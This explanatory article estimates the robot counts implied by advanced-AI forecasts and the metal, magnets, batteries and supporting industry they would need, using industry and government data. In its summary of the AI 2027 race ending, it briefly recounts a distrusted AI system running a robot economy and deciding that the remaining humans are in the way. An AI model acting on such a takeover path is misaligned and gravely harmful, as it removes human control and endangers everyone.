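# Energy and raw material demands of an exponentially growing robot stock

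## How many robots do the scenarios expect, and by when?

A robot that can do a factory worker's job can also help make more robots. In several forecasts of advanced AI, the number of working robots therefore grows exponentially, doubling every year or faster, once AI systems can run machines as well as people do. Some writers call this an industrial explosion, by analogy with the intelligence explosion they expect in software. The robot counts that the forecasts imply for 2030 differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and estimates of the electricity, steel, copper and aluminium needed for the growth depend mostly on which count is used.

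Suppose a thousand robots can build a thousand more in a year. The resulting two thousand robots build another two thousand in the second year, and the four thousand then at work build four thousand more in the third. Growth is exponential because robot output (the number of robots made per year) rises in proportion to the robot stock (the number at work at a given moment). The doubling time is how long the stock takes to double, which is one year in this example.

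Each robot needs motors, gears, a battery, a frame and chips. Making these parts requires mining ore and smelting metal, and every step uses electricity. Robots also need equipment to work with. A second thousand robots would add little output in a factory whose machines already keep the first thousand busy. So if the number of robots is to keep doubling, the supporting capital (the factories, power plants, grids, mines and transport that robots need in order to work and be copied) must eventually double too.

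While robots are few, nobody notices their demand for energy and raw materials, because the existing economy is large enough to supply whatever they need. But each doubling adds as many robots as already exist, and seven doublings multiply the stock by 128. Purchases that are a negligible share of world output one year can therefore be a large share not many years later.

### The checkpoints in *AI 2027*

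*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) gives dates for this process. It is a story about the next few years with two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". The robot figures below come from the race ending, in which an American AI company keeps using a system that it has reason to distrust. By mid-2028 that system's successor is far more capable than the best humans in every field, and both the United States and China want to arm themselves quickly.

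To speed the build-up, the two governments create special economic zones where AI acts as the central planner and the usual permits and rules do not apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers move to the zones and build factories, following detailed instructions that the AI sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity makes weapons or consumer goods, but most of it goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month. *AI 2027* estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year without outside trade, and that it doubles faster in practice because it can trade with the human economy.

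A year later, by late 2029, the zones are crowded with robots and factories, and new zones open around the world. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean. It then spreads over prairies and icecaps for about three months, until the AI decides in mid-2030 that the remaining humans are in the way.

The authors base the one-year figure on several reference points, though they acknowledge that all of this is hard to predict. The modern human economy doubles about every twenty years, and China's has at times doubled in under ten. A car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, which suggests to them that a fully robotic economy under superintelligent management might also copy itself in less than a year. Plants and insects double in weeks, so the authors allow that very refined robots might eventually do the same.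 *The Industrial Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, and Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) also arrive at about one year for a fully automated economy.

The car factory is a weaker basis for estimates than it seems, because producing its own weight in cars is not the same as producing another car factory. The weight comparison also leaves out the industries that supply the factory's steel, glass and electricity.

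The reference points for doubling in a year and in weeks both assume that raw materials do not run short. In the scenario, the zones first convert existing factories to make robots, much as the United States converted car plants to make planes and tanks in the Second World War. The robots then help build better factories, and the zones buy what they need from the human economy. This works until the robot economy is as large as the human one and has to find its own ore and energy. By then, the factories have produced huge quantities of robotic mining equipment and solar panels in anticipation.

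This order of events is reasonable, and it explains why the first doublings could come faster than in a self-sufficient economy. It also depends heavily on the stockpile. A new mine needs more than mining equipment, and the zones would have to start preparing to supply themselves while they are still making robots as fast as they can.

### The authors' later dates

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later, as they explained in a November 2025 note. Those medians have since moved both later and earlier. The milestone they track most closely is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from Kokotajlo's research group,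 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

The AI Futures Project's next update, later in 2026, moved the dates slightly earlier again. The group also graded the original scenario and found that real AI progress was roughly 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo adds that a pace nearer 60% would mean early 2028. These forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it.

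None of this gives a direct date for the robots. A crude adjustment is to stretch the whole timeline. If events from April 2025 onward moved at three-quarters of the predicted speed, production would reach a million robots a month in early 2030 instead of at the end of 2028. A delay of that size matters to anyone planning a copper mine, but it doesn't change how much copper a given number of doublings takes, and the original dates are still more convenient to test.

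The AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander describes how the treaty partners confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all sides monitor, and still see their economies grow by double-digit and even triple-digit percentages a year.

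In this plan, the treaty partners cap their production of robots and computing hardware at "only" fourfold growth a year, according to a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots, and permits become so scarce that each costs on the order of $200,000. The reviewer finds that price low given the scenario's other assumptions and expects the cap to slow economic growth significantly.

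Under the treaty in the authors' restrained scenario, robot production can still quadruple each year, which means doubling every six months. That is faster than the one-year doubling time they gave in 2025 for a self-sufficient zone economy.

### A slower count, from the factory floor

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) start instead from current production. They estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids, robots with roughly the shape of a human body, in 2025. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but they distrust the trend because the numbers are still tiny and few of today's humanoids can do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing.

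The number of robots made each year depends on what counts as a robot. By the same count, manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025. Most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners, and if those count, world production passed a million robots a month some time ago. The million a month in *AI 2027* is remarkable only if the robots can take over a person's manual work, as the scenario requires. Humanoids are the closest to this now in production.

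Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become good enough for most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited and removing any funding constraint. They assume the world would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then. To estimate how fast output could grow from there, they first looked at earlier shocks. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it; for tanks, the multiple rose from about 2.6 to 4.5. Synthetic rubber output went from no growth to 4.65-fold growth a year, but the industry still took four years to build. Similar accelerations would bring humanoid output to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

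Denain and Rivière's second estimate, based on the actual constraints, is lower. One constraint is the time it takes to build factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is realistic for China when money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although refitting an existing car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Much of 2028 would therefore be spent building capacity. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of floor space, or about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

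The other early limit is the supply of reducers, the sets of gears between a robot's motors and its joints. A reducer trades a motor's speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year. At six of these per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them go to humanoids. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold under a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Very dexterous hands would lower the number of humanoids, because every finger joint needs its own gears.

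Taking all the limits into account, they call 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. *AI 2027* has 12 million a year, between the plausible range and the 15 million threshold, two years before that.

The two accounts make different assumptions, though. In *AI 2027*, a superintelligence runs the programme from the first day. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human engineers and managers throughout, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots. They expect that feedback to shorten their timelines once the first few waves of robots are at work. Their report is good evidence about the starting point and the first obstacles, but weaker evidence about what happens after a few million capable robots exist.

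### Stock, output and three cases

To compare such different stories one has to get from output to stock and back. If a stock S doubles every T years, it stands at S × 2^(t/T) after t years. Output is the speed at which that quantity grows, which calculus gives as the stock times the natural logarithm of 2, divided by T. Since that logarithm is 0.693,

output per year = 0.693 × stock ÷ doubling time in years.

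The million robots a month at the end of 2028 equals 12 million a year. With a doubling time of one year, the matching stock is 12 ÷ 0.693, or about 17 million. Over the following year the factories make another 17 million, as output rises from 12 million to 24 million a year. The formula leaves out worn-out robots, but this makes little difference when growth is this fast, because if robots last eight years, those retiring now were built when annual output was 256 times smaller.

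Three growth paths cover most of the range between the forecasts. Each is calculated from a starting point and a doubling time, and nobody has proposed any of them as a prediction.

In the slow case, Denain and Rivière's range, output reaches 5 to 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030. The stock would then be somewhere between 3 and 8 million, depending on how much of the growth comes late. This case is slow in its level of output, mainly because it starts from so little. Reaching that range from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 still requires output to double every six to eight months.

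The yearly case starts from the *AI 2027* figure of 12 million robots a year, with a stock of 17 million at the end of 2028, and doubles both every year. The fast case starts from the same stock and doubles it every three months.

| Date | Slow: stock (output per year) | Yearly: stock (output per year) | Fast: stock (output per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | – | 17 million (12 million) | 17 million (48 million) |
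| End of 2029 | – | 35 million (24 million) | 277 million (768 million) |
| End of March 2030 | – | 41 million (29 million) | 554 million (1.5 billion) |
| Mid-2030 | – | 49 million (34 million) | 1.1 billion (3.1 billion) |
| End of 2030 | 3–8 million (5–10 million) | 69 million (48 million) | – |
| End of 2032 | – | 277 million (192 million) | – |
| End of 2034 | – | 1.1 billion (768 million) | – |

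The starting stock of 17 million is probably too high, because in the scenario the zones are only a few months old at the end of 2028 and could hardly have made that many robots. This matters little if doubling takes a year, since a shortfall of 13 million at the start would still be 13 million in 2032, when the stock is 277 million. If doubling takes three months, a stock of 17 million requires an output of 48 million a year, or 4 million a month. Production would have to quadruple almost immediately from the scenario's 1 million a month.

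The last scenes of *AI 2027* do not fit the yearly case, even though its stated doubling time is about a year or somewhat less. Yearly doubling gives about 40 million robots by early 2030, or one for every two hundred people and every nine square kilometres of ocean. Factories and solar panels take up far more room than robots, so the area covered by industry does not directly give the number of robots. Still, it is hard to see how a workforce of that size could have filled two generations of industrial zones and large parts of the sea, and then go on to fill the prairies within three months.

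In their own summary, the authors write that economic growth in the story accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32. An economy that had doubled every twenty years would then double every seven or eight months. At that rate, there would be just under 70 million robots by the end of March 2030, still too few to close the gap. The robot economy could grow faster than the economy as a whole, but to have hundreds of millions of robots at work by then, it would need to double every three or four months, which is close to the rate in the fast case.

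Doubling every three months means sixteen-fold growth in a year, compared with 4.65-fold for the fastest of the wartime programmes, and each of those programmes made a single product and could draw on the rest of a national economy. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* puts world car production at about 90 million vehicles a year, or 135 billion kilograms, and the weight of a robot at about 80 kilograms. If car makers switched entirely to robots and produced half the weight in robots that they now produce in cars, they would make about 0.8 billion robots a year. The fast case passes that rate around the beginning of 2030 and needs more than three times that rate by the middle of the year.

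## How much metal goes into one robot, and into hundreds of millions?

A humanoid robot weighs about as much as a person, and most of that weight is aluminium and steel. In the yearly case, output reaches 192 million robots a year at the end of 2032. Building that many would take about 0.2% of the steel the world now makes, 4% of the copper and between 5 and 6% of the aluminium. It would also take nearly three times the world's current output of rare earth magnets. These magnets sit in the motors that move a robot's joints, and almost all of them come from China.

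This count covers the robots only. The metal in the factories, power plants and mines behind them comes on top.

### What one humanoid contains

*The next commodity battleground*, by Nikolic at the commodity research firm CRU, gives the fullest public breakdown of the materials in a humanoid. It lists a total weight of 50 to 90 kg, including 17 to 25 kg of aluminium (mostly in the frame), 4 to 8 kg of copper, 4 to 8 kg of battery metals (lithium, nickel and cobalt) and 1 to 2 kg of rare earths. The rest is steel, plastics and other materials.

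S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of copper demand up to 2040, also gives a range of 4 to 8 kg of copper, for a robot of about 60 kg. The motors and actuators contain 2 to 3.5 kg, the wiring contains 1 to 2 kg, and the rest is in the battery, sensors and chips. The two firms may well have used a common source, since their ranges are identical, so this is perhaps a single estimate.

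Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, is the best reference for the battery. According to Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots*, it carries a 2.3 kWh pack that lasts for about eight hours of mixed work. Adamas, a research firm that follows rare earths and battery metals, calculates that ten billion such robots would use 14 years' worth of world lithium supply. If yearly supply is roughly the 2024 output, each robot would need 0.3 kg of lithium. The cell chemistry puts the minimum for a pack of this size at just under 0.2 kg. A robot that works around the clock might need three packs, which would bring its lithium to 0.9 kg.

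Nikolic's figure for battery metals looks high compared with the Oregon Group's. The group, which publishes on critical minerals, estimates that 63 million robots would need 83,000 tonnes of nickel and 12,000 tonnes of cobalt. That is about 1.5 kg per robot, or less than 2 kg with lithium included. Nikolic may have assumed a much larger battery or several spares.

Estimates of magnet weight agree more closely. Adamas Intelligence's *First US humanoid pure play IPO readied* gives a figure of over 30 tonnes of magnets for every 10,000 humanoids, or a little over 3 kg each, and Argus Media reports industry estimates of 3.5 to 4 kg. Neodymium magnets are mostly iron and about 30% rare earths by weight, so 3.5 kg of magnets contain about 1 kg of rare earths, the bottom of Nikolic's range. The top, 2 kg, would mean about 6.5 kg of magnets.

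The steel figure is the least certain because Nikolic groups steel with plastics and other parts, which together make up the remaining 25 kg or so of a 60 kg robot. The split of 15 kg for steel and 10 kg for the rest is a guess, but steel is so abundant that a more accurate figure would not affect the conclusions.

| Per humanoid | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 50 kg | 60 kg | 90 kg |
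| Aluminium | 17 kg | 21 kg | 25 kg |
| Steel | 10 kg | 15 kg | 30 kg |
| Plastics, electronics and other parts | 5 kg | 10 kg | 15 kg |
| Copper | 4 kg | 6 kg | 8 kg |
| Neodymium magnets | 3 kg | 3.5 kg | 6.5 kg |
| Lithium | 0.2 kg | 0.3 kg | 0.9 kg |
| Battery capacity | 2.3 kWh | 2.3 kWh | 6.9 kWh |

Nickel, cobalt and graphite in the battery account for most of the 4 kg missing from the central column.

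### From one robot to three billion a year

At 60 kg each, 192 million robots weigh 11.5 million tonnes. World steel output is close to 1.9 billion tonnes a year, so building them entirely of steel would take only 0.6% of it. In the fast case, robot production reaches about 3 billion a year by mid-2030. These robots would weigh 180 million tonnes, about a tenth of world steel output and more than all the cars now built worldwide in a year.

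The same multiplication, using the central weights, works for each material. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), one of the U.S. Geological Survey's annual commodity summaries, puts refined copper output in 2025 at 29 million tonnes, including recycled metal. *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026), from the same series, puts lithium output outside the United States at 290,000 tonnes. Smelters make a little over 70 million tonnes of new aluminium a year.

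The total for magnets is less certain. The Oregon Group quotes an Adamas forecast that demand will nearly quadruple between 2024 and 2040, to more than 880,000 tonnes, which implies about 230,000 tonnes in 2024. The table also includes dysprosium, a rare earth that makes magnets resist heat.

| Share of current world output | Slow, end of 2030: 10 million robots a year | Yearly, end of 2030: 48 million | Yearly, end of 2032: 192 million | Yearly, end of 2034, or fast, end of 2029: 768 million | Fast, mid-2030: 3.1 billion |
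|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Copper | 0.2% | 1% | 4% | 16% | 64% |
| Aluminium | 0.3% | 1.4% | 5.5% | 22% | 89% |
| Lithium | 1% | 5% | 20% | 79% | 3.2 times |
| Dysprosium (with terbium) | 12% | 58% | 2.3 times | 9 times | 37 times |
| Neodymium magnets | 15% | 73% | 2.9 times | 12 times | 47 times |

Magnets run short first. At 3.5 kg per robot, the world's current magnet output would be enough for 66 million humanoids a year if none went to cars, wind turbines or any other use. The yearly case passes that limit in mid-2031 and the fast case in early 2029. At the high estimate of 6.5 kg per robot, the limit falls to 35 million a year.

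Lithium runs short next, at nearly a billion robots a year. Battery production sets almost the same limit. Denain and Rivière put it at 2 billion kWh a year, and 192 million packs of 2.3 kWh would use 22% of that. Aluminium runs short at 3.5 billion robots a year and copper at almost 5 billion. Gear reducers would limit production long before any of these materials, but only until their makers build more plants.

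### Magnets in the joints

An electric motor turns because two magnetic fields push and pull on each other. In a typical joint motor, one field comes from permanent magnets fixed to the rotor, the part that spins, and the other from copper coils around it. A controller switches the current from coil to coil so the coils' field rotates ahead of the rotor and pulls it around. The turning force, or torque, grows with the strength of both fields, so stronger magnets allow a smaller motor or a smaller current for the same torque.

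Motor weight matters more in a robot than in most machines, because the shoulder has to lift the elbow motor along with whatever the hand is holding. A heavier elbow motor needs a stronger shoulder motor, and the hips and knees have to carry the extra weight of both. Stronger magnets allow lighter motors, and neodymium-iron-boron magnets are among the strongest permanent magnets in industrial use. The market research firm IDTechEx finds that more than 95% of the motors in humanoids contain rare earth magnets.

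A neodymium magnet weakens as it heats up. If it gets too hot while the magnetic field from the motor's coils opposes its own, it permanently loses part of its magnetisation. Replacing a few per cent of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium, two of the "heavy" rare earths, prevents this. The motors of a robot that lifts loads all day run warm, often with little room for cooling, so their magnets need some of this protection.

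A humanoid's magnets need less heavy rare earth than an electric car's. According to *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, by the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, an electric car has about half the magnet weight of a humanoid, but its magnets are of a grade with 2.8 times as much heavy rare earth per kilogram. The foundation concludes that making about 26 million humanoids a year would match the heavy rare earth demand of the whole electric car industry in 2025, roughly 1,470 tonnes. This works out at 57 grams per robot. World sales in 2024 were 2,700 tonnes of dysprosium and 800 tonnes of terbium. Together, the foundation treats these as equivalent to 4,700 tonnes of dysprosium, because terbium is more effective per gram. That would be enough for about 83 million robots a year.

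That limit is slightly higher than the one for finished magnets, but it is probably harder to raise. More magnet plants would raise output as long as they could get neodymium, which several countries mine. Dysprosium is less abundant, and the ores rich in it are mostly one type of clay, so it costs more. According to *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026), dysprosium oxide averaged $239 a kilogram in 2025 and terbium oxide $1,010, while neodymium oxide cost $73.

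Neodymium supply could also become a problem. The magnets for 192 million robots would contain about 200,000 tonnes of rare earth metal, nearly all of it neodymium and the closely related praseodymium. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, puts world mine output in 2025 at 390,000 tonnes of oxide for all rare earths combined. Much of that is cerium and lanthanum, which are of little use in these magnets. Companies that mine neodymium also have to sell the cerium and lanthanum that come with it, or write them off.

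Robot makers could, however, pay far more than they do now. At average 2025 prices, the copper, lithium, neodymium, praseodymium and dysprosium in one humanoid cost about $170. If the robot can do a factory worker's job, a tenfold rise in these prices would hardly matter to its buyer, but it would hurt a company selling vacuum cleaners or cheap cars. Robot makers would outbid other users, who would go without or redesign their motors. But this would free up little metal for robots. Electric cars sold in 2025 contained 30,100 tonnes of magnets, enough for fewer than 9 million humanoids.

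### Supply from one country

China's share of the rare earth industry grows with each step from mining to magnet making. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the permanent magnets. Contrary Research's *Restoring American Rare Earth Independence* (2026) puts China's share of heavy rare earth processing at 99%.

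Other countries are building their own supply, but at a scale that suits the car industry. The IEA expects projects announced by early 2026 to give countries outside China more than 50,000 tonnes of mining capacity by 2035. Planned capacity for metals, alloys and finished magnets is only about 18,000 tonnes, measured by rare earth content. If all of that went into humanoids, it would be enough for about 17 million a year, which the yearly case reaches in mid-2029. Building this capacity is difficult partly because few companies outside China make the equipment, and delivery can take several years.

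The Chinese government restricted rare earth exports in 2010 and again in April 2025, the second time in response to American tariffs and chip controls. Exporters needed a licence for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply for two months. The IEA found that some car makers ran their plants below capacity or stopped them for a time. The government then granted licences and exports recovered, but magnets from outside China still sold at a large premium.

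The evidence on robot makers is thinner. China Money Network's *China's Dominance in Robotics Industry Raises Supply Chain Concerns* (2026) reports that the licences affected production of Optimus, but the article promotes a company that wants to sell rare earths from outside China. Any shortage must have come from delays in approving shipments rather than physical scarcity, because all the humanoids made in 2025 needed only about 56 tonnes of magnets, a tiny fraction of one per cent of output.

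In October 2025 China added five more elements to the list and claimed control over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. It suspended these additions a month later as part of a deal with the United States. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension has been extended by two months, to 10 January 2027. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the suspension never covered the April rules, so exporters of dysprosium and terbium still need licences.

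Robots themselves have since become part of the dispute. In July 2026 China threatened to retaliate against an American ban on Chinese robot imports, with rare earths as one means of pressure, according to Stan's *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban* (2026). Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026) reports that from 29 December, Chinese companies will also need licences to export advanced legged robots, robot joints and some robot software. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) puts the weight threshold for whole robots at 65 to 80 kg, so many humanoids would be too light to be covered. The rule on joints may matter more, because buying finished joints from China, with the motor, magnets and gears already inside, was one way for foreign companies to avoid needing the magnets.

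In *AI 2027*, the United States and China build competing robot zones. The Chinese zones would have a domestic supply of magnets, while the American ones would have to stockpile magnets years ahead, build a domestic magnet industry, which hardly exists today, or use different motors.

### Motors without rare earths

The simplest replacement is ferrite, the cheap ceramic material in refrigerator magnets. A ferrite magnet's field is about a third as strong as a neodymium magnet's. Since torque rises roughly in proportion to field, current and motor volume, a ferrite motor of the same basic design would need about three times the volume to produce the same torque. Good design can avoid some of this increase. So can a faster motor with more gearing, but the extra gearing adds friction and makes the joint less responsive.

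Other motors have no permanent magnets. Induction motors and wound-rotor motors create the rotor's field with electric current, and reluctance motors rely on the shape of an iron rotor. The first two must continuously draw current to maintain a field that a permanent magnet supplies without using power. This is a particular drawback for a battery-powered robot, which spends much of its time holding an arm or a load still.

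Adamas Intelligence warns that magnet-free motors would raise demand for copper, but the increase looks manageable. If switching to them doubled the copper in every motor and actuator, 192 million robots would need at most another 670,000 tonnes a year, or 2.3% of refined copper output. The switch would also eliminate the robots' demand for magnets, which would otherwise be almost three times what the world makes.

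S&P Global (2026) reported in February that Japanese companies, including Proterial and Aichi Steel, are developing permanent magnets without rare earths. So far robot makers have shown little interest. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, a newsletter analysis of patents by evidenceengineering, finds neodymium magnets in every major humanoid under commercial development, and no patents from the robots' makers on actuators without such magnets. Much of the engineering already exists, because Toyota, Nissan and Mitsubishi Electric have worked on reducing rare earths in car motors since the mid-2000s.

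Makers can also use less magnet material per robot, as makers of industrial robots already do to save money. SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* projects 15% more robots in 2026 but only 9% more magnets, or about 5% less magnet material per robot. At that pace it would take 13 years to halve the magnet content, while in the yearly case robot output doubles every year. Supply restrictions can speed up such savings. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan cut its total demand for rare earths by 30%, according to the IEA.

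Magnets are therefore the first material to run short, but they probably don't set a firm limit on the number of robots. A shortage would make robots heavier or slower, or make them use more power, and manufacturers would need time to redesign the joints and retool the motor plants. That delay matters much more if output doubles every three months than if it doubles every year.

### Robots in other shapes

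A robot workforce doesn't have to be humanoid. A robot that stays at one workstation doesn't need legs, and it can run on a power cable instead of a battery, which saves the battery's lithium. Robots that move around can use wheels, which need fewer motors than legs. Denain and Rivière count about 81,000 four-legged robots made in 2025, five times as many as humanoids.

Other shapes do not always save metal, though. SMM estimates that industrial robots used 16,783 tonnes of magnets in 2025. Factories made 570,000 robotic arms that year, so this comes to nearly 30 kg per arm, about eight times as much as in a humanoid. The two counts may not cover exactly the same machines, but it is plausible that arms use more, because many are built to swing heavy parts at high speed. A workforce of large arms could therefore reach the magnet limit sooner than a workforce of humanoids, while small wheeled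 machines with two light arms would reach it later.

### Why published forecasts sound calmer

S&P Global's copper study includes humanoid robots as a possible new source of demand in 2040. It uses five outside projections, ranging from 250 million to 10 billion robots at work that year, and assumes that each new robot contains 8 kg of copper. A stock of one billion robots, the middle projection, would require making 205 million in 2040, using 1.6 million tonnes of copper, or 6% of current demand. A stock of 10 billion, the highest projection, would require making 2.1 billion that year, using 16.5 million tonnes.

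The first of these is almost exactly the yearly case at the end of 2032, when 192 million robots would need 1.15 million tonnes of copper at 6 kg each, or 1.5 million tonnes at 8 kg. The two estimates therefore largely agree on the metal in each robot, but S&P Global's gives mines eight more years to increase production. Mines would need that time, because even before counting humanoids, S&P Global expects copper supply to fall 10 million tonnes short of demand by 2040 unless supply expands.

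Nikolic expects still fewer robots: 100 million a year in 2040 and 400 million a year in 2050, which would then use 10 million tonnes of aluminium and 2.4 million tonnes of copper a year. The forecast starts from the jobs that humanoids could take over, about 40% of the world's, and then slows adoption in each country depending on its wages, education and infrastructure. The robot stock levels off once those jobs are filled. In *AI 2027* the robots' main job is to build more robots and factories, so the number of existing human jobs doesn't limit the robot stock.

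Adamas comes closest to testing that kind of growth. It finds that to reach Elon Musk's projection of ten billion humanoids by 2040, output would have to grow by 99% every year for a decade from 5 million a year in 2030. This is the yearly case with a later start. Adamas calls the outcome "almost certainly impossible". It says robots could help mine the metal, but the extra supply would be far too small. It expects output in 2040 to be under 50 million robots a year, less than 1% of what the projection requires. The yearly case reaches 50 million a year around the end of 2030.

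## How much more do the factories, power plants and mines behind the robots need?

Each working humanoid would need roughly 20 to 60 tonnes of steel in the machines, factory buildings, power plants, railways and mines that support it, compared with about 15 kg in the robot itself. It would also need 350 kg or more of copper in that equipment, compared with 6 kg in the robot. Metal demand therefore depends much more on how much equipment each robot works with than on the robot's design.

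A robot making gears for another robot needs a machine tool, which needs a solid floor, a roof and electricity. It also needs steel bar from a mill, which needs furnaces, rollers and ore. Once robot production needs more than existing industry can spare, each new batch of robots requires new equipment at every stage from the mine to the factory.

Nobody can measure a robot economy yet, so an estimate has to start from the human one. It is the amount of metal now serving industry, divided by the number of people who work with that metal.

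### The metal already in use

An in-use stock is the metal now contained in buildings, machines and infrastructure. Researchers usually estimate it by adding up the metal that went into new products each year, assuming a lifetime for each kind of product, and subtracting what has worn out. *Dynamic Analysis of Global Copper Flows* (Glöser, Soulier and Tercero Espinoza, 2013) does this for copper in 17 kinds of use. It estimates that of the roughly 550 million tonnes mined between 1910 and 2010, about 350 million were still in use in 2010. The other 200 million lay in landfills, had dissipated through wear and corrosion, or remained in the ground in disused cables and pipes. The International Copper Association's more recent *Copper Recycling* reports that two-thirds of the 690 million tonnes produced in the last hundred years, or about 460 million tonnes, are still in use.

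*Efficiency stagnation in global steel production* (Wang, Ryberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the stock of steel in use was about 25 billion tonnes in 2015, including 16 billion in buildings. New products contained 209 kg of steel per person in 2025, or about 1.7 billion tonnes in total, according to the World Steel Association's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). Old products leaving use probably removed around half a billion tonnes from the stock that year. Net growth at about that pace since 2015 would bring the stock to roughly 35 billion tonnes in 2025.

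The figures for aluminium and cement are rougher. Smelters have made about 1.9 billion tonnes of aluminium, and if 70% is still in use, the stock is about 1.3 billion tonnes. Song, Han and colleagues counted about 200 million tonnes in China alone in 2016 (*China material stocks and flows account for 1978–2018*, 2021). Cement makers have produced perhaps 120 billion tonnes, and little of it is ever taken out of use. *Maintenance and Expansion* (Wiedenhofer, Steinberger and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that more than 80% of the cement used in the United States over a century was still in place.

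| | In use today | Current output per year | Years of output in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 35 billion tonnes | 1.9 billion tonnes | 18 |
| Copper | 460 million tonnes | 23 million tonnes (mined) | 20 |
| Aluminium | 1.3 billion tonnes | 72 million tonnes (newly smelted) | 18 |
| Cement | 95 billion tonnes | 4 billion tonnes | 24 |

A robot economy that duplicated everything people have built would thus need about two decades of current output. The figure for copper is sometimes given as 35 years of mining at today's rate, which counts all of the roughly 800 million tonnes mined in history. That total includes metal that people threw away or lost over many generations, and a second stock built within a few years would not have to repeat those losses.

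In another respect, two decades is too optimistic, because most of today's output only replaces copper that leaves use. According to the International Copper Association's *Stocks and Flows*, 23.2 million tonnes of copper went into new products in 2020 while 13.7 million tonnes left use, so the stock grew by only 9.5 million tonnes. At that pace, doubling the stock would take almost fifty years.

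All these stock estimates are uncertain. *Quantifying material stocks in long-lived products* (Streeck, Baumgart and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 studies and found that most worldwide estimates for a category such as buildings differ by no more than a factor of 2.4. Estimates for single materials often differ by more.

### From tonnes per job to tonnes per robot

Most of this metal is not used to make things. *Material and Carbon Footprints of Machinery Capital* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the best starting point for estimating the part that is. It estimates that it took 7.3 billion tonnes of metal to make the machinery in use in 2019, including trucks, computers and office furniture, but not household goods. Manufacturing and mining together use about 40% of this machinery, utilities and transport 9% each, construction 6%, and services and farming the rest. Jiang and colleagues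 measured these shares in carbon emissions, so the calculation here assumes that the metal divides in the same way.

The industries that a robot economy would have to copy hold about 4.7 billion tonnes of machinery. Roughly 1.05 billion people work in them, which gives 4.5 tonnes per job. This somewhat overstates the machines' weight, because it counts all the metal used to make them, including offcuts that were melted down again.

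Structures add about as much again, but the evidence for this is thin. Buildings probably hold about 22 billion tonnes of steel today, most of it in homes, shops and offices. If a seventh of that is in factories and warehouses, and the railways, pipelines and power plants that serve industry contain another 3 billion tonnes, the total is about 6 billion tonnes, or a little under 6 tonnes per job. The guess of 3 billion tonnes is at least the right order of magnitude. *Recycling fossil infrastructure for cleaner energy transitions* finds 1.34 billion tonnes of steel in the world's oil and gas equipment, pipelines, coal mines and fossil power plants, although some of this is machinery already counted.

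This adds up to about 10 tonnes of steel per industrial job, or 30% of all the steel in use. The same 30% share gives 0.37 tonnes of aluminium and 27 tonnes of cement per job. For copper, a 40% share seems fairer because power grids and industrial motors use so much of it, and that gives 0.175 tonnes per job.

These are world averages, and they include many workshops with hardly any machines. Workers in rich countries have far more equipment. Jiang and colleagues find 2.9 tonnes of machinery metal per inhabitant in Germany, 3.4 in the United States and 4.6 in Japan, against 1.0 worldwide. The International Copper Association counts 85.8 million tonnes of copper in use in the United States and Canada, about 230 kg per person, which is four times the world average. The high estimate therefore uses three times the world average for metals, but only twice for cement, because cement use differs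 less between countries. Song and colleagues count about 14 tonnes of cement per person in China already in 2013.

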